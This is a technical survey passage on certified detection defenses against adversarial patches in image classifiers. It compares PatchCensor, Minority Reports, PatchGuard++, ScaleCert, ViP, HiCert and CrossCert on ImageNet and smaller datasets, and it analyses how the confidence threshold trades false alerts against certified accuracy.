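Certified accuracy falls as patches grow, because larger patches need larger masks. Huang and colleagues tested PatchCensor with seven patch sizes, from 0.5% to 25% of the image. On a 224×224-pixel image, these patches are 16 to 112 pixels wide, in steps of 16. The largest patch needs a mask 128 pixels wide, which hides a third of the image.

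PatchCensor masks whole blocks of 16×16 pixels, so its certified accuracy falls in steps as the patch grows. Li and colleagues calculate that a patch 18 to 33 pixels wide can touch at most three blocks in each direction. One certificate therefore covers all of these sizes, and the result for a "2%" patch, which is 32 pixels wide, also applies to a 33-pixel patch.

These are the certified accuracies after fine-tuning on images with hidden regions.

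| Patch, share of image | Width at 224×224 | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB | Food-101 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 16 pixels | 95.7% | 83.1% | 72.6% | 73.7% |
| 2.0% | 32 pixels | 92.8% | 70.3% | 67.6% | 69.4% |
| 4.6% | 48 pixels | 88.3% | 61.3% | 63.4% | 65.0% |
| 8.2% | 64 pixels | 82.9% | 49.3% | 58.7% | 60.5% |
| 12.8% | 80 pixels | 75.5% | 43.9% | 53.5% | 55.4% |
| 18.4% | 96 pixels | 66.7% | 35.6% | 47.2% | 50.7% |
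| 25.0% | 112 pixels | 55.9% | 28.3% | 42.3% | 45.6% |

PatchCensor follows the strict agreement rule, so false alerts increase as certified accuracy falls. On ImageNet, the false alert rate rises from 10.9% at the smallest patch size to 44.7% at the largest. On road signs, it rises from 14.2% to 70.6%, although the base model classifies over 96% of the signs correctly at both sizes.

Road signs also benefit most from fine-tuning. Without it, certified accuracy at the largest patch size is only 6.7%, and the defense raises an alert on 93% of the signs that the base model classifies correctly, nearly as many as the detector that always alerts. On ImageNet, fine-tuning adds 1.7 points at the smallest size and 8.5 at the largest. On Food-101, it subtracts 4.5 points at the smallest size and adds 5.7 at the largest, so it isn't always worth doing for small patches.

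The decline is smaller with a better base model. With MAE and no fine-tuning for the defense, Li and colleagues' ViP falls from 77.7% to 53.4% on ImageNet over the same range of masks. On CIFAR-10, Huang and colleagues found that their adapted version of Minority Reports, which uses a ResNet-50, did better than PatchCensor for patches of 18.4% and above. At 25% it reached 65.6%, almost ten points more than PatchCensor. Huang and colleagues suggest that an older kind of network, if trained to handle hidden regions, may be more robust on simple images.

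Zhou and colleagues tested HiCert on the same seven widths and compared it with the strict agreement rule. HiCert accepts some wrong masked predictions if the base model makes them with low confidence, but it raises more alerts. They plot each defense's certified accuracy as a fraction of its own value at 16 pixels. They write that HiCert stays above 90% on ImageNet with MAE, which must mean 90% of its 16-pixel value, not 90% of the images, since the base model is right on only 82.5% of them.

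Multiplying by the starting values gives the actual certified accuracies.

| Dataset and base model | Defense | C at 16 pixels | Fraction left at 112 pixels | C at 112 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, MAE | strict agreement rule | 71.7% | 65.6% | 47.0% |
| ImageNet, MAE | HiCert | 82.1% | over 90% | over 73.9% |
| CIFAR-100, ordinary vision transformer | strict agreement rule | 81.7% | 50.5% | 41.3% |
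| CIFAR-100, ordinary vision transformer | HiCert | 87.4% | 62.7% | 54.8% |

For the strict agreement rule on ImageNet, 47.0% implies a false alert rate of 43%, close to PatchCensor's 44.7% at the same width. This calculation doesn't work for HiCert, because its certificates also cover clean images that raise an alert. HiCert's slower decline shows that its protection holds up well against large patches, but it doesn't show how many clean images pass without an alert.

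All these figures assume a single patch. When Li and colleagues certified ViP against two patches at once, certified accuracy for the smallest masks fell from 77.7% to 42.0%. Two patches can be far apart, so a single mask that covers both has to be very large. Li and colleagues keep the mask as small as they can by letting it wrap around the edges of the image, but it still hides about 41% of the image. Against two patches of up to 81 pixels each, only 4.8% of images are certified.

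### Small objects

A mask that hides 5% of a photograph may hide most of the object in it. Huang and colleagues tested this by shrinking CIFAR-10 images and padding them back to 32×32 pixels. They kept the patch at 5×5 pixels, or 2.4% of the padded image.

| Size of the shrunken picture | A | C | F = 1 − C/A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32×32 (original) | 98.8% | 88.9% | 10.1% |
| 28×28 | 98.3% | 84.5% | 14.1% |
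| 24×24 | 97.8% | 77.9% | 20.3% |
| 20×20 | 96.7% | 66.6% | 31.1% |

The base model loses only about two points of raw clean accuracy, but the false alert rate triples. The cause seems to be much the same as with large patches. After the images are enlarged for the base model, the 20×20 picture is 140 pixels wide and PatchCensor needs masks 64 pixels wide, so one mask can hide 21% of the picture. On full-size CIFAR-10 pictures, the masks for 12.8% patches hide 18% of the picture and certified accuracy is 75.5%, while the masks for 18.4% patches hide 25% and certified accuracy is 66.7%. Certified accuracy on the shrunken pictures is at the lower end of that range.

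Huang and colleagues ran this test mainly to compare detection with recovery. Among the recovery defenses, PatchGuard fell from 53.2% to 10.8% and De-randomized Smoothing from 51.9% to 1.0%. Both combine predictions from small parts of the image, and when the object is small, most of those parts contain little or none of it. The comparison favors detection because its task is easier, but the recovery defenses clearly lose a much larger share of their certificates. These recovery defenses are older, and the result may not apply to those that hide one small region at a time.

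Huang and colleagues divided ImageNet photographs into five equal groups by the share of the image that the object's bounding box covers. In the group with the smallest objects, certified accuracy for a patch covering 2.4% of the image was 51.0% for PatchCensor, 18.7% for PatchGuard and 11.0% for De-randomized Smoothing. As a rough comparison, PatchCensor reaches 61.9% over all of ImageNet with masks of the same size and no fine-tuning.

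Small objects are hard to certify, and road signs are harder still even though they nearly fill their pictures, because in both cases a mask can cover whatever distinguishes one label from another. On a sign, this may be a single digit. Zhou and colleagues show a photograph of a large combination lock that the base model labels correctly until a mask covers the dial, the small part that determines the label. The model then labels it "padlock" with 95% confidence.

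### Tests with real attacks

Certified accuracy is a worst-case figure, so real attacks might succeed much less often than it implies. Zhou and colleagues tested this for HiCert, PatchGuard++ and the strict agreement rule, and believe they were the first to run real patch attacks against certified detection defenses.

The evaluation used 500 clean images each from ImageNet, CIFAR-100 and GTSRB, all at 224×224 pixels, with patches 32, 64 and 96 pixels wide (2.0%, 8.2% and 18.4% of the image). MAE was the base model throughout. The attack started from 80 random patches per image and improved each one over 150 steps using the base model's gradients, which measure how each pixel affects the output. The result was checked after every step, and the defense was counted as failing on an image if any of the up to 12,000 attempts produced a wrong label and no alert.

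The defense success ratio is the share of images on which a defense never failed. On the same images, it cannot be lower than the certified ratio, because no attack can succeed on an image with a valid proof. It was never lower in the results, and the gap between the two ratios depended on the dataset.

On ImageNet, the strict agreement rule failed against 32-pixel patches on almost all the uncertified photographs, so its success ratio was only slightly above the certified accuracy of 69.3%. On CIFAR-100, the rule failed on between 18.6% and 27.7% of images, depending on patch size. The lower figure probably belongs to the smallest patch, in which case the attack succeeded on about three quarters of the uncertified images at that size.

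On GTSRB, the rule failed on 6.8% to 18.8% of signs. The lower figure fits the 32-pixel patch, since about 25.7% of signs have no certificate at that size and Zhou and colleagues report successful attacks on more than a quarter of those. The rule therefore withstood the attack on about 93% of signs at that size, although only 74.3% had a certificate.

HiCert did better, with a success ratio above 80% for every dataset and patch size. Zhou and colleagues highlight an ImageNet comparison where HiCert reached 94% and the strict agreement rule reached 67.2%. They don't give the patch size, but it was probably 64 or 96 pixels. The 67.2% is slightly below the 69.3% certified at 32 pixels, though with a sample of 500 images that difference could be chance. In the same sentence, they report results for PatchGuard++ as low as 6.4%. That is less than half of PatchGuard++'s lowest certified accuracy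 at 32 pixels, a difference too large to be likely by chance.

These ratios may still be too favorable to the defenses. The attack had full access to the base model but did not use knowledge of the defense, although the usual threat model allows this. To get past the strict agreement rule, a patch must lie under a mask that already produces a wrong label on the clean image, and must push every other prediction to that same label. An attacker who knew the masks could look for such positions first and target that label from the start. For road signs, the share that is actually safe from a 32-pixel patch is therefore between 74% and 93%, and a better attack could lower the upper figure.

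## The confidence threshold and the trade-off it sets

The strict agreement rule gives every masked prediction the same weight. Suppose a defense applies 36 masks to a clean photograph and 35 of the masked predictions are "mud turtle". If the last one is "terrapin", the defense raises an alert, even if the base model gave "terrapin" a confidence of only 20%. (A classifier scores every label between 0 and 1, the scores add up to 1, and the highest score is its confidence in the prediction.)

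A defense can reduce false alerts by ignoring masked predictions whose confidence is below a threshold, τ. Minority Reports and PatchGuard++, two early detection defenses, use such a threshold. However, the defense may then miss attacks that the ignored predictions would have revealed.

### Minority Reports

McCoyd and colleagues use larger masks, and more of them, than the basic proof requires. To detect a 5×5 patch, they move a 7×7 grey square across the image one pixel at a time. On a 28×28 MNIST image, the square has 22 × 22 = 484 positions. The base model runs once for each position, and its scores for all ten digits fill one cell of a prediction grid.

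Because the square is two pixels wider than the patch, it can cover the patch from three positions in each direction. The patch therefore has no effect on a 3×3 block of cells. If the base model handles masked images well, all nine cells have the true label, even when the attacker has changed most of the others. The true label is then in the minority, which gives the defense its name.

The simplest version of the defense has three steps:

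1. It goes through every 3×3 block in the prediction grid. On MNIST there are 20 × 20 = 400 of them.
2. If all nine predictions in a block agree, the block votes for that label. Otherwise it abstains.
3. If all the votes are for one label, the defense outputs that label. If two labels have votes, it raises an alert.

An isolated error does no harm here, because a false alert requires nine neighboring predictions with the same wrong label.

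The full version replaces the unanimous vote in step 2 with an average. For each label, the defense takes the nine confidence scores in the block, drops the lowest and averages the other eight:

average = (sum of the nine scores − lowest score) / 8

The block votes for the label if this average is at least τ, and abstains if no label reaches τ. With τ = 0.9, a block votes for "7" if eight cells give "7" a score of 0.95, whatever score the ninth cell gives it. If all nine cells give "7" a score of 0.85, the block abstains, even though they all predict "7".

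McCoyd and colleagues certify an image only if every block votes for the true label. Wherever the attacker places the patch, one block contains only predictions that the patch cannot affect, so that block still votes for the true label. The rest of the proof is the same as under the strict agreement rule, with votes in place of single predictions. A single abstention invalidates the proof, because the attacker might place the patch where only the abstaining block could have revealed it, and the analysis assumes that the attacker controls all the other blocks.

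McCoyd and colleagues describe a clean MNIST digit that the base model classifies as a 3 under most masks and as a 5 under one cluster of masks. With unanimous voting, both labels get votes and the defense raises a false alert. With τ = 0.9, the blocks in the cluster abstain and the defense labels the digit a 3 without an alert. But a patch hidden by the masks of an abstaining block would now go undetected.

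The defense works only if the base model can classify masked images accurately. McCoyd and colleagues trained their model on images with a randomly placed square hidden, and gave it a second input that marks the hidden pixels. This changed its accuracy on whole images by at most 0.3 points. They found the defense "extremely ineffective" without training on masked images.

The Princeton INSPIRE Research Group, which publishes the code for PatchCleanser, later found a gap in the proof. Only one position of the square fully hides a patch in the top left corner of the image, because the square cannot extend beyond the image. The attacker can then affect every prediction except one, so no block is safe. Dropping the lowest score even helps the attacker, because the one unaffected prediction is likely to give the wrong label its lowest score in the block that contains it.

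The same problem arises for any patch less than two pixels from an edge. On a 32×32 image, this affects 208 of the 784 possible positions for a 5×5 patch. The group fixes the problem by starting the masks two pixels outside the image. In their ImageNet tests, voting in blocks improved the results significantly with the original, unsound masks but made little difference with the corrected ones. McCoyd and colleagues' certified accuracies may therefore be somewhat too high.

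### Results on small images

McCoyd and colleagues report three settings for each dataset, all for a 5×5 patch. The τ labels below give only the order of the settings, and the false alert rates are approximate values calculated from N = A(1 − F).

| Dataset | τ | A | N | C | False alert rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | low | 92.5% | 78.8% | 77.6% | 14.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | middle | 92.5% | 90.6% | 62.1% | 2.1% |
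| CIFAR-10 | high | 92.5% | 92.4% | 43.8% | 0.1% |
| Fashion MNIST | low | 93.8% | 85.4% | 84.3% | 9.0% |
| Fashion MNIST | middle | 93.8% | 93.0% | 69.4% | 0.9% |
| Fashion MNIST | high | 93.8% | 93.9% | 42.0% | about 0% |
| MNIST | low | 99.6% | 95.1% | 94.9% | 4.5% |
| MNIST | middle | 99.6% | 99.0% | 75.8% | 0.6% |
| MNIST | high | 99.6% | 99.4% | 64.2% | 0.2% |

These are averages over four training runs, with a standard deviation of at most 1.1 points. The CIFAR-10 base model might have done better, since other researchers had reached 94.0% with the same network.

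The baseline is an earlier defense that uses interval bound propagation, which computes worst-case limits for the values in each layer of the network. It had 47.8% clean accuracy and 30.3% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, and 92.9% and 62.0% on MNIST. Even at its highest threshold, Minority Reports scores higher on both measures. The comparison favors Minority Reports, though, because the baseline certifies recovery, which is harder than certifying detection.

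As τ rises, removing the same number of false alerts lowers certified accuracy more. On CIFAR-10, going from the low to the middle setting raises alert-free clean accuracy by 11.8 points and lowers certified accuracy by 15.5. Going from the middle to the high setting raises alert-free clean accuracy by only 1.8 points and lowers certified accuracy by another 18.3. On Fashion MNIST, the last 0.9 points of alert-free clean accuracy come with a 27.4-point loss of certified accuracy.

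An image that loses its certificate usually still gets a correct label and no alert, so the loss isn't visible in everyday use. At the high setting on CIFAR-10, 48.6% of all images get a correct label and no alert but have no certificate, which is more than the 43.8% that have one.

### Why Minority Reports could not run on ImageNet

Moving a mask one pixel at a time is practical on a tiny image but not on a photograph. A 32×32 patch would need a 34×34 mask, which has 191 × 191 = 36,481 positions on a 224×224 image. Testing the 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs would take about 1.8 billion runs of the base model.

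McCoyd and colleagues suggest moving the mask in larger steps. Wherever the patch is, nine of the masks must still cover it, so each mask must be three steps wider than the patch. With 16-pixel steps, 100 masks would be enough, but each would be 80 pixels wide and hide 12.8% of the photograph, compared with 2.3% for the 34-pixel mask. They did not test larger steps on large images.

### PatchGuard++

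Xiang and Mittal reduce the cost by masking features instead of pixels. Their defense works as follows:

1. The network computes a grid of features from the image, each from a small window of pixels.
2. It classifies the image from all the features, which gives the label y₀.
3. The defense erases one square of features and classifies the image from the rest, which gives a label y₁ with confidence c₁. It repeats this for every position of the square.
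4. If any y₁ differs from y₀ and its c₁ is above τ, the defense raises an alert. Otherwise it outputs y₀.

Most of the computation is in step 1, which runs only once per image. According to Xiang and Mittal, Minority Reports needs 100 times as much computation as PatchGuard++ on CIFAR-10.

For a patch p pixels wide and windows r pixels wide at steps of s pixels, the square must be

w = (p + r − 1) / s

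features wide, rounded up. With a 32-pixel patch, 33-pixel windows and steps of 8 pixels, this gives a square of 8×8 features.

In PatchGuard++, individual predictions abstain rather than blocks of nine. An image is certified if every masked prediction on the clean image is correct and has confidence above τ. The confidence condition ensures that the masked prediction the patch cannot affect does not abstain.

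Xiang and Mittal tested the defense against patches covering 2% of the image on ImageNet and ImageNette and 2.4% on CIFAR-10.

| τ | ImageNette N / C | ImageNet N / C | CIFAR-10 N / C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 96.9% / 87.7% | 62.9% / 28.0% | 84.8% / 68.9% |
| 0.7 | 96.6% / 90.2% | 62.7% / 32.0% | 82.5% / 71.7% |
| 0.6 | 96.1% / 91.8% | 62.1% / 35.5% | 80.2% / 74.3% |
| 0.5 | 95.3% / 92.9% | 60.9% / 39.0% | 78.0% / 76.3% |

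(Their introduction gives 92.2% instead of 92.9% for the ImageNette result at τ = 0.5.)

For ImageNet, the paper also reports an alert-free clean accuracy of 56.1% and a certified accuracy of 45.4% at τ = 0.3. It compares these with 54.6% and 26.0% for PatchGuard, the same team's earlier recovery defense. Some of the 19.4-point gain in certified accuracy comes from detection being an easier task than recovery.

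Xiang and Mittal write that as τ falls, certified accuracy rises much faster than clean accuracy drops. Their ImageNet table supports this, with certified accuracy gaining 11 points and clean accuracy losing 2. On CIFAR-10, the gain and loss are nearly equal, at 7.4 and 6.8 points. At lower thresholds on ImageNet, the loss is larger than the gain. Xiang's *patch defense leaderboard* lists a setting of PatchGuard++ where both measures are 49.8%, as under the strict agreement rule. Between τ = 0.3 and that setting, certified accuracy gains 4.4 points and clean accuracy loses 6.3.

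The base model's raw clean accuracy on ImageNet is 63%, so the false alert rate is about 0.2% at τ = 0.8, 3% at τ = 0.5, 11% at τ = 0.3 and 21% at the strictest setting.

On CIFAR-10, PatchGuard++ and Minority Reports have nearly the same trade-off between clean and certified accuracy. At an alert-free clean accuracy of 84.8%, PatchGuard++ has a certified accuracy of 68.9%, compared with 69.7% for Minority Reports when interpolated linearly between its low and middle settings. So the main advantage of PatchGuard++ at this image size is speed.

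### Which images gain and which lose

Under the PatchGuard++ rule, raising τ removes alerts from some images and certificates from others. For a clean image that the base model labels correctly, let h be the highest confidence among the wrong masked predictions and q the lowest confidence among all masked predictions.

- If at least one masked prediction is wrong, the defense raises an alert when h > τ. Raising τ can remove this alert, but the image never gets a certificate.
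- If all masked predictions are correct, the defense never raises an alert. The image has a certificate when q > τ, and raising τ can remove it.

As τ increases, N therefore rises or stays the same, while C falls or stays the same. When τ is close to 0, every masked prediction counts, so the defense follows the strict agreement rule and N = C. As τ approaches 1, N approaches the raw clean accuracy and C approaches zero.

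An image that stops causing false alerts was therefore already uncertified, so removing its alert loses no certificate, although it may make an attack on that image easier to hide. The certificates that are lost belong to images that the base model classified correctly under every mask, but with low confidence under at least one.

### Minority Reports with PatchCleanser's masks

Xiang and colleagues made Minority Reports computationally practical on ImageNet by replacing its masks with PatchCleanser's. For a 32×32 patch, they use 36 masks, each 64 pixels wide and placed at most 33 pixels apart. Their base model is a vision transformer trained on images with hidden regions, and its raw clean accuracy is 84.8%.

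The result is less like the original Minority Reports than its name suggests. After finding the gap in the proof, the Princeton group dropped the 3×3 blocks because they made little difference on ImageNet once the masks were sound. The remaining method applies the PatchGuard++ rule to pixels and takes the label from the whole image, so N = A(1 − F) holds exactly.

Xiang lists three settings. Since the base model labels 84.8% of the photographs correctly, subtraction gives the share in each of the last three columns.

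| τ | N | C | False alert rate | Correct, certified | Correct, no alert, no certificate | Correct, false alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| low | 74.3% | 74.3% | 12.4% | 74.3% | 0% | 10.5% |
| middle | 81.8% | 66.6% | 3.5% | 66.6% | 15.2% | 3.0% |
| high | 84.7% | 32.4% | 0.1% | 32.4% | 52.3% | 0.1% |

Raising the threshold from the low to the middle setting removes false alerts on 7.5% of all photographs and certificates on 7.7%, so about one certificate is lost for each false alert removed. Raising it from the middle to the high setting removes false alerts on another 2.9% but certificates on another 34.2%, a loss of nearly twelve certificates for each false alert removed.

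The middle setting looks like a reasonable compromise for most purposes. At the high setting, more than half of the photographs get a correct label and no alert, but also no proof. This makes the high setting hard to justify unless false alerts are extremely harmful or attacks are very rare.

The number of masks matters less than the threshold. With nine masks instead of 36, each mask has to be 96 pixels wide and hides 18% of the photograph. At the low setting, certified accuracy falls only from 74.3% to 71.2%, while the base model runs about a quarter as often. At the middle setting, nine masks give 81.0% clean accuracy and 62.1% certified accuracy.

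### Detection and recovery at the same clean accuracy

PatchCleanser's recovery defense, which uses the same base model and the same 36 masks, labels 83.9% of clean photographs correctly and certifies 62.1%. Detection at the low setting certifies 74.3%, but it also raises an alert on 12.4% of the photographs that the base model labels correctly.

Xiang and colleagues compared detection with recovery at equal clean accuracy by plotting detection's results over a range of confidence thresholds. At a clean accuracy of around 84%, detection certifies about 60% of photographs, roughly the same as recovery. They warn that the two certified accuracies are not directly comparable, because recovery gives a stronger guarantee.

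Recovery is the harder task, but it has about the same certified accuracy as detection at this point because the two certificates require different things. Recovery requires a correct prediction, at any confidence, under every pair of masks, while detection requires a correct prediction with high confidence, but only under each mask individually. A photograph can pass either test and fail the other, so the two defenses may certify different photographs.

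Detection certifies clearly more photographs than recovery only if users accept more false alerts. If they want almost none, recovery gives a stronger guarantee for about the same share of photographs. Recovery takes more computation when predictions disagree, because it may have to test 36 second masks for each first mask with a minority label, while detection always needs 37 runs of the base model. PatchCleanser took about 0.67 seconds per clean photograph on one graphics card.

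Recovery has also improved since then. Xiang lists a newer training method that brings PatchCleanser to 82.4% clean accuracy and 64.9% certified accuracy, close to detection's 81.8% and 66.6% at the middle setting. *CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues) describes a recovery defense that needs only one round of masking and has certified accuracy up to 13.4 points higher than PatchCleanser's.

### What a single pair of numbers hides

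Every threshold gives a different pair of clean and certified accuracies, so the results of a detection defense with a threshold form a curve. The Princeton group's script computes 20 pairs, for thresholds from 0 to 0.95. The leaderboard shows three of them for each version of a defense, and a comparison table in a paper often has room for only one.

Even three pairs of clean and certified accuracy can give a misleading picture of the curve between them. A straight line between the middle and high settings in the table above gives a certified accuracy of about 41% at a clean accuracy of 84%. The actual figure is about 60%, because the curve stays high before dropping steeply. Anyone who estimated certified accuracy from the leaderboard would conclude that recovery is far ahead at that point.

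The choice of threshold can also reverse a ranking. Xiang lists three base models with and without training on masked images. One of them is ResMLP, a network that uses simple fully connected layers to mix information between parts of the image.

| Base model | Trained on masked images | Low τ, N = C | Middle τ, N / C | High τ, N / C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer | yes | 74.3% | 81.8% / 66.6% | 84.7% / 32.4% |
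| Vision transformer | no | 72.8% | 81.4% / 64.4% | 84.4% / 37.6% |
| ResNet-50 | yes | 68.3% | 77.8% / 59.9% | 82.1% / 29.2% |
| ResNet-50 | no | 63.4% | 78.2% / 51.0% | 82.3% / 32.7% |
| ResMLP | yes | 67.5% | 75.4% / 60.8% | 80.1% / 26.7% |
| ResMLP | no | 67.6% | 75.0% / 62.1% | 80.3% / 46.4% |

Training on masked images adds 4.9 points to ResNet-50's certified accuracy at the low threshold, but at the high threshold the model without this training is ahead on both measures. The two versions of ResMLP are practically equal at the low threshold, but the one without the training leads by almost 20 points at the high threshold. Its false alert rate there is slightly higher (0.6% compared with 0.1%), which may explain part of the lead. Models with the training probably do worse at the high threshold because the training makes them less confident, so more of their correct predictions fall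 below it.

For the same reason, using the same τ for two base models does not make the comparison fair. It is better to compare them at the same false alert rate. At a rate between 3% and 4%, PatchGuard++ certifies 39.0% of ImageNet photographs and the vision transformer certifies 66.6%.

ViP's certified accuracy of 74.6% comes from the strict agreement rule, so it should be compared with PatchGuard++'s 49.8%, not the 39.0% that appears in most tables. This reduces ViP's lead from 35.6 percentage points to 24.8. The false alert rates still differ, at about 11% for ViP and 21% for PatchGuard++.

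## How certified accuracy on ImageNet rose

In 2021, the highest certified accuracy Xiang and Mittal reported for PatchGuard++ on ImageNet was 39.0% against a patch covering 2% of the image. A year later, Li and colleagues reached 74.6% with ViP. A stricter alert rule accounts for part of the difference, and the rest comes from base models that are more accurate or whose predictions change less often when a mask hides part of the image.

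### From restricted networks to ordinary ones

PatchGuard++ requires a network whose features each depend on a small window of the image, and that network labels only 63% of clean ImageNet photographs correctly. A photograph counts as certified only if its label is correct, so certified accuracy could not exceed 63%, however good the masks were.

Ordinary networks are much more accurate, but the defense then has to mask pixels and run the whole network again for every mask. *ScaleCert* (Han, Xu and colleagues) estimates that this takes about 49 seconds per photograph on a fast graphics card with the masks of *Minority Reports*. At that speed, the 50,000 validation photographs would take about four weeks.

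ScaleCert saves time by skipping masks that cannot matter. The idea came from a pattern in the first layer of the network. Han and colleagues took the 200 most active positions in that layer and grouped them into clusters. On about 75% of photographs with a patch, there was only one cluster, but most clean photographs had at least three. The defense works as follows:

1. It keeps the most active 10% to 20% of positions in an early layer and sets the rest to zero. Han and colleagues fine-tune a ResNet-50 to work under this restriction.
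2. It traces which pixels can influence the surviving positions, and skips every mask that touches none of them.
3. It merges masks that overlap heavily. At one setting this leaves 25 masks, each 77 pixels wide, and the check takes 0.22 seconds.
4. It raises an alert if a block of neighboring masks all give the same new label, or if the most common masked prediction differs from the prediction on the whole image. A few scattered disagreements do not cause an alert.

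A clean photograph earns a certificate if the base model is right under every mask that ScaleCert tests.

Huang and colleagues saved time more simply, by moving each mask in steps of 16 pixels, so 144 masks are enough for a 2% patch. They used this scheme in an adapted Minority Reports, which hides pixels from a ResNet-50, and in PatchCensor, which hides blocks from a vision transformer. Without fine-tuning, the two base models are almost equally accurate on whole photographs, at 80.6% for the ResNet-50 and 81.8% for the transformer. But certified accuracy is 56.0% with the ResNet-50 and 67.2% with the transformer, because the transformer keeps its label far more often when a region is missing. Huang and colleagues chose a transformer partly because earlier research had found this kind of network robust to missing blocks.

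(The 67.1% in their abstract is almost certainly PatchCensor's result without fine-tuning.)

### The gap that ScaleCert appeared to close

Han and colleagues describe ScaleCert as the first certified defense to largely reduce the gap between clean and certified accuracy. Their main results support this only if clean accuracy means alert-free clean accuracy.

| Patch | Base model (A) | Clean, no alert (N) | Certified (C) | N − C | A − C |
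|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 75.0% | 62.8% | 60.4% | 2.4 points | 14.6 points |
| 2% | about 74% | 58.5% | 55.4% | 3.1 points | about 19 points |
| 3% | about 74% | 56.4% | 52.8% | 3.6 points | about 21 points |

The base-model accuracies come from a separate table in which Han and colleagues vary the share of positions that ScaleCert keeps. For the 2% patch, these accuracies range from 73.8% to 74.6%.

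The difference N − C counts only the photographs that get a correct label and no alert but have no certificate. Any defense can reduce it to zero by adopting the strict agreement rule, even if it then certifies very few images. PatchGuard++ does this at its strictest setting, where both measures are 49.8%. Han and colleagues compared ScaleCert with a more tolerant setting of PatchGuard++, which had 61.6% clean accuracy and 33.9% certified accuracy. The confidence threshold causes most of that gap of nearly 28 points.

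The difference A − C is more informative, because it is the share of photographs that the base model labels correctly but the defense cannot certify. It is about 19 points for ScaleCert with a 2% patch and 13 points for PatchGuard++ at its strictest setting.

The false alert rates of these two settings are almost equal, at about 21%. (ScaleCert's is 19.9% if calculated from the leaderboard's slightly lower base-model accuracy.) At this rate, ScaleCert improves certified accuracy by 5.6 points, not the 21.5 points in Han and colleagues' comparison. A more accurate base model accounts for all of this improvement, because ScaleCert certifies only about 75% of the photographs that its base model labels correctly, compared with 79% for PatchGuard++.

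It is also unclear whether ScaleCert's certificates are full proofs. Zhou and colleagues, in their HiCert paper, describe ScaleCert's guarantee as not deterministic. The ScaleCert paper, by Han and colleagues, gives a theorem and a proof, but it also says that the defense "may be incapable of rare examples that violate our assumption".

ScaleCert's proof may have a gap because its masks depend on the picture. The usual proof needs a mask that hides the patch and under which the base model classified the clean photograph correctly. ScaleCert selects and merges masks based on which early features are strongest, and a patch can change those features, so the attacked photograph may get different masks from the clean one. Han and colleagues' proof deals with the original masks, and they add that the merged masks still cover them. This ensures that some mask hides the patch, but that mask may never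 have been tested on the clean photograph. Zhou and colleagues may have had a different objection in mind, and this one does not show that an attack exists. But until someone settles the question, 55.4% is less well supported than the other figures in this section.

### Training for missing regions

Li and colleagues used PatchCensor's set of masks but changed the base model. They tried DeiT, a vision transformer whose training relies heavily on altered copies of the training pictures, and MAE, which is pretrained to fill in hidden parts of pictures. They did not train either model for the defense.

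| Base model | A | C | C/A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary vision transformer (PatchCensor) | 81.8% | 67.2% | 82.2% |
| DeiT (ViP) | 81.9% | 71.4% | 87.2% |
| MAE (ViP) | 83.7% | 74.6% | 89.1% |

DeiT is the most useful comparison because it is only 0.1 points more accurate than the ordinary transformer on whole photographs, yet its certified accuracy is 4.2 points higher. The defense and the masks are also practically the same, so the gain must come from how the model handles missing regions.

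Li and colleagues also tested masks that run the full height of the photograph. For a 2% patch, such a mask hides 21% of the photograph instead of 4.6%, but only 12 masks are needed instead of 144. MAE's certified accuracy falls by only four points, to 70.6%, which is still higher than PatchCensor's with small masks. For the smallest patches, the time to certify a photograph falls from 0.92 to 0.11 seconds.

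Fine-tuning the base model on pictures with hidden regions is less reliable. It slightly improves both measures for PatchCensor, but with the adapted Minority Reports it lowers A from 80.6% to 75.5% and barely raises C, from 56.0% to 56.3%.

The false alert rate of the adapted Minority Reports nevertheless falls from 30.5% to 25.4%, mostly because the fine-tuned model labels fewer photographs correctly, which leaves fewer correct labels on which to raise a false alert. A lower false alert rate is therefore not always an improvement if A has fallen too. Here, only 0.3% more of the photographs get a correct label and no alert, and users have more reason to doubt the labels they do get, because silent accuracy falls from 93.0% to 89.3%.

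Larger models do not clearly help. Huang and colleagues tested PatchCensor with three sizes of vision transformer on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. The smallest, with 22 million parameters, had the highest certified accuracy, even though its raw clean accuracy was 80.5%, compared with 82.2% for a model with 304 million parameters. Huang and colleagues suggest that the larger models may have overfitted, but a small difference on 1,000 photographs could also be chance. For certified recovery, however, Li and colleagues found that a larger version of MAE raised clean accuracy by 4.1 points and certified accuracy by 5.8 points.

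### Two defenses that check each other

Like all certificates based on strict agreement, ViP's do not stop an attacker from forcing an alert on any photograph. In *CrossCert*, Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2024) try to prevent this for at least some images by combining two recovery defenses that work in different ways.

The first is a modified PatchCleanser, which applies masks in pairs. The second cuts the image into many small pieces, classifies each piece and takes a vote. A patch can touch only a limited number of pieces, so it can't overturn a large enough lead. For example, if all five pieces of an image are classified as "panda" and a patch can touch at most two of them, "panda" still wins by at least three votes to two.

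CrossCert outputs PatchCleanser's label. It raises an alert if the vote gives a different label, or if PatchCleanser finds no label that stays the same under every second mask and falls back on the majority label. PatchCleanser normally adds second masks only to masked images with a minority label. An attacker could exploit this shortcut to force the fallback on a certified image, so CrossCert would raise an alert even though the label was right. CrossCert therefore uses a modified PatchCleanser that adds second masks to every masked image, which prevents this attack.

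CrossCert gives two kinds of certificate:

- A detection certificate means that no patch can lead both defenses to the same wrong label without an alert.
- An "unwavering" certificate means that no patch can change the label or cause an alert. An image earns it if both defenses can certify recovery of the same label.

With CrossCert, 63.2% of ImageNet photographs have a correct label and a detection certificate for a 2% patch, and 39.5% have a correct label and an unwavering certificate. (In the HiCert paper, Zhou and colleagues give the first figure as 64.8%, which may come from a later version.) When Zhou and colleagues reran the other defenses for comparison, PatchCensor certified 66.2% and ViP 74.0%, so CrossCert did not raise the highest certified accuracy.

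The second certificate seems worth losing a few points of certified accuracy. On two in five photographs, the attacker can do no harm at all. This matters most where an alert can itself cause harm, as on a public road.

### The results on a common basis

The table below gives all these results for ImageNet and a 2% patch. A dagger marks a computed value, and the other values are published. The false alert rate is 1 − N/A, which equals 1 − C/A for defenses with the strict agreement rule because N equals C for them.

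| Defense | A | N | C | False alert rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchGuard++, τ = 0.5 | 63.0% | 60.9% | 39.0% | 3.3%† |
| PatchGuard++, strictest setting | 63.0% | 49.8% | 49.8% | 21%† |
| ScaleCert | about 74% | 58.5% | 55.4% | about 21%† |
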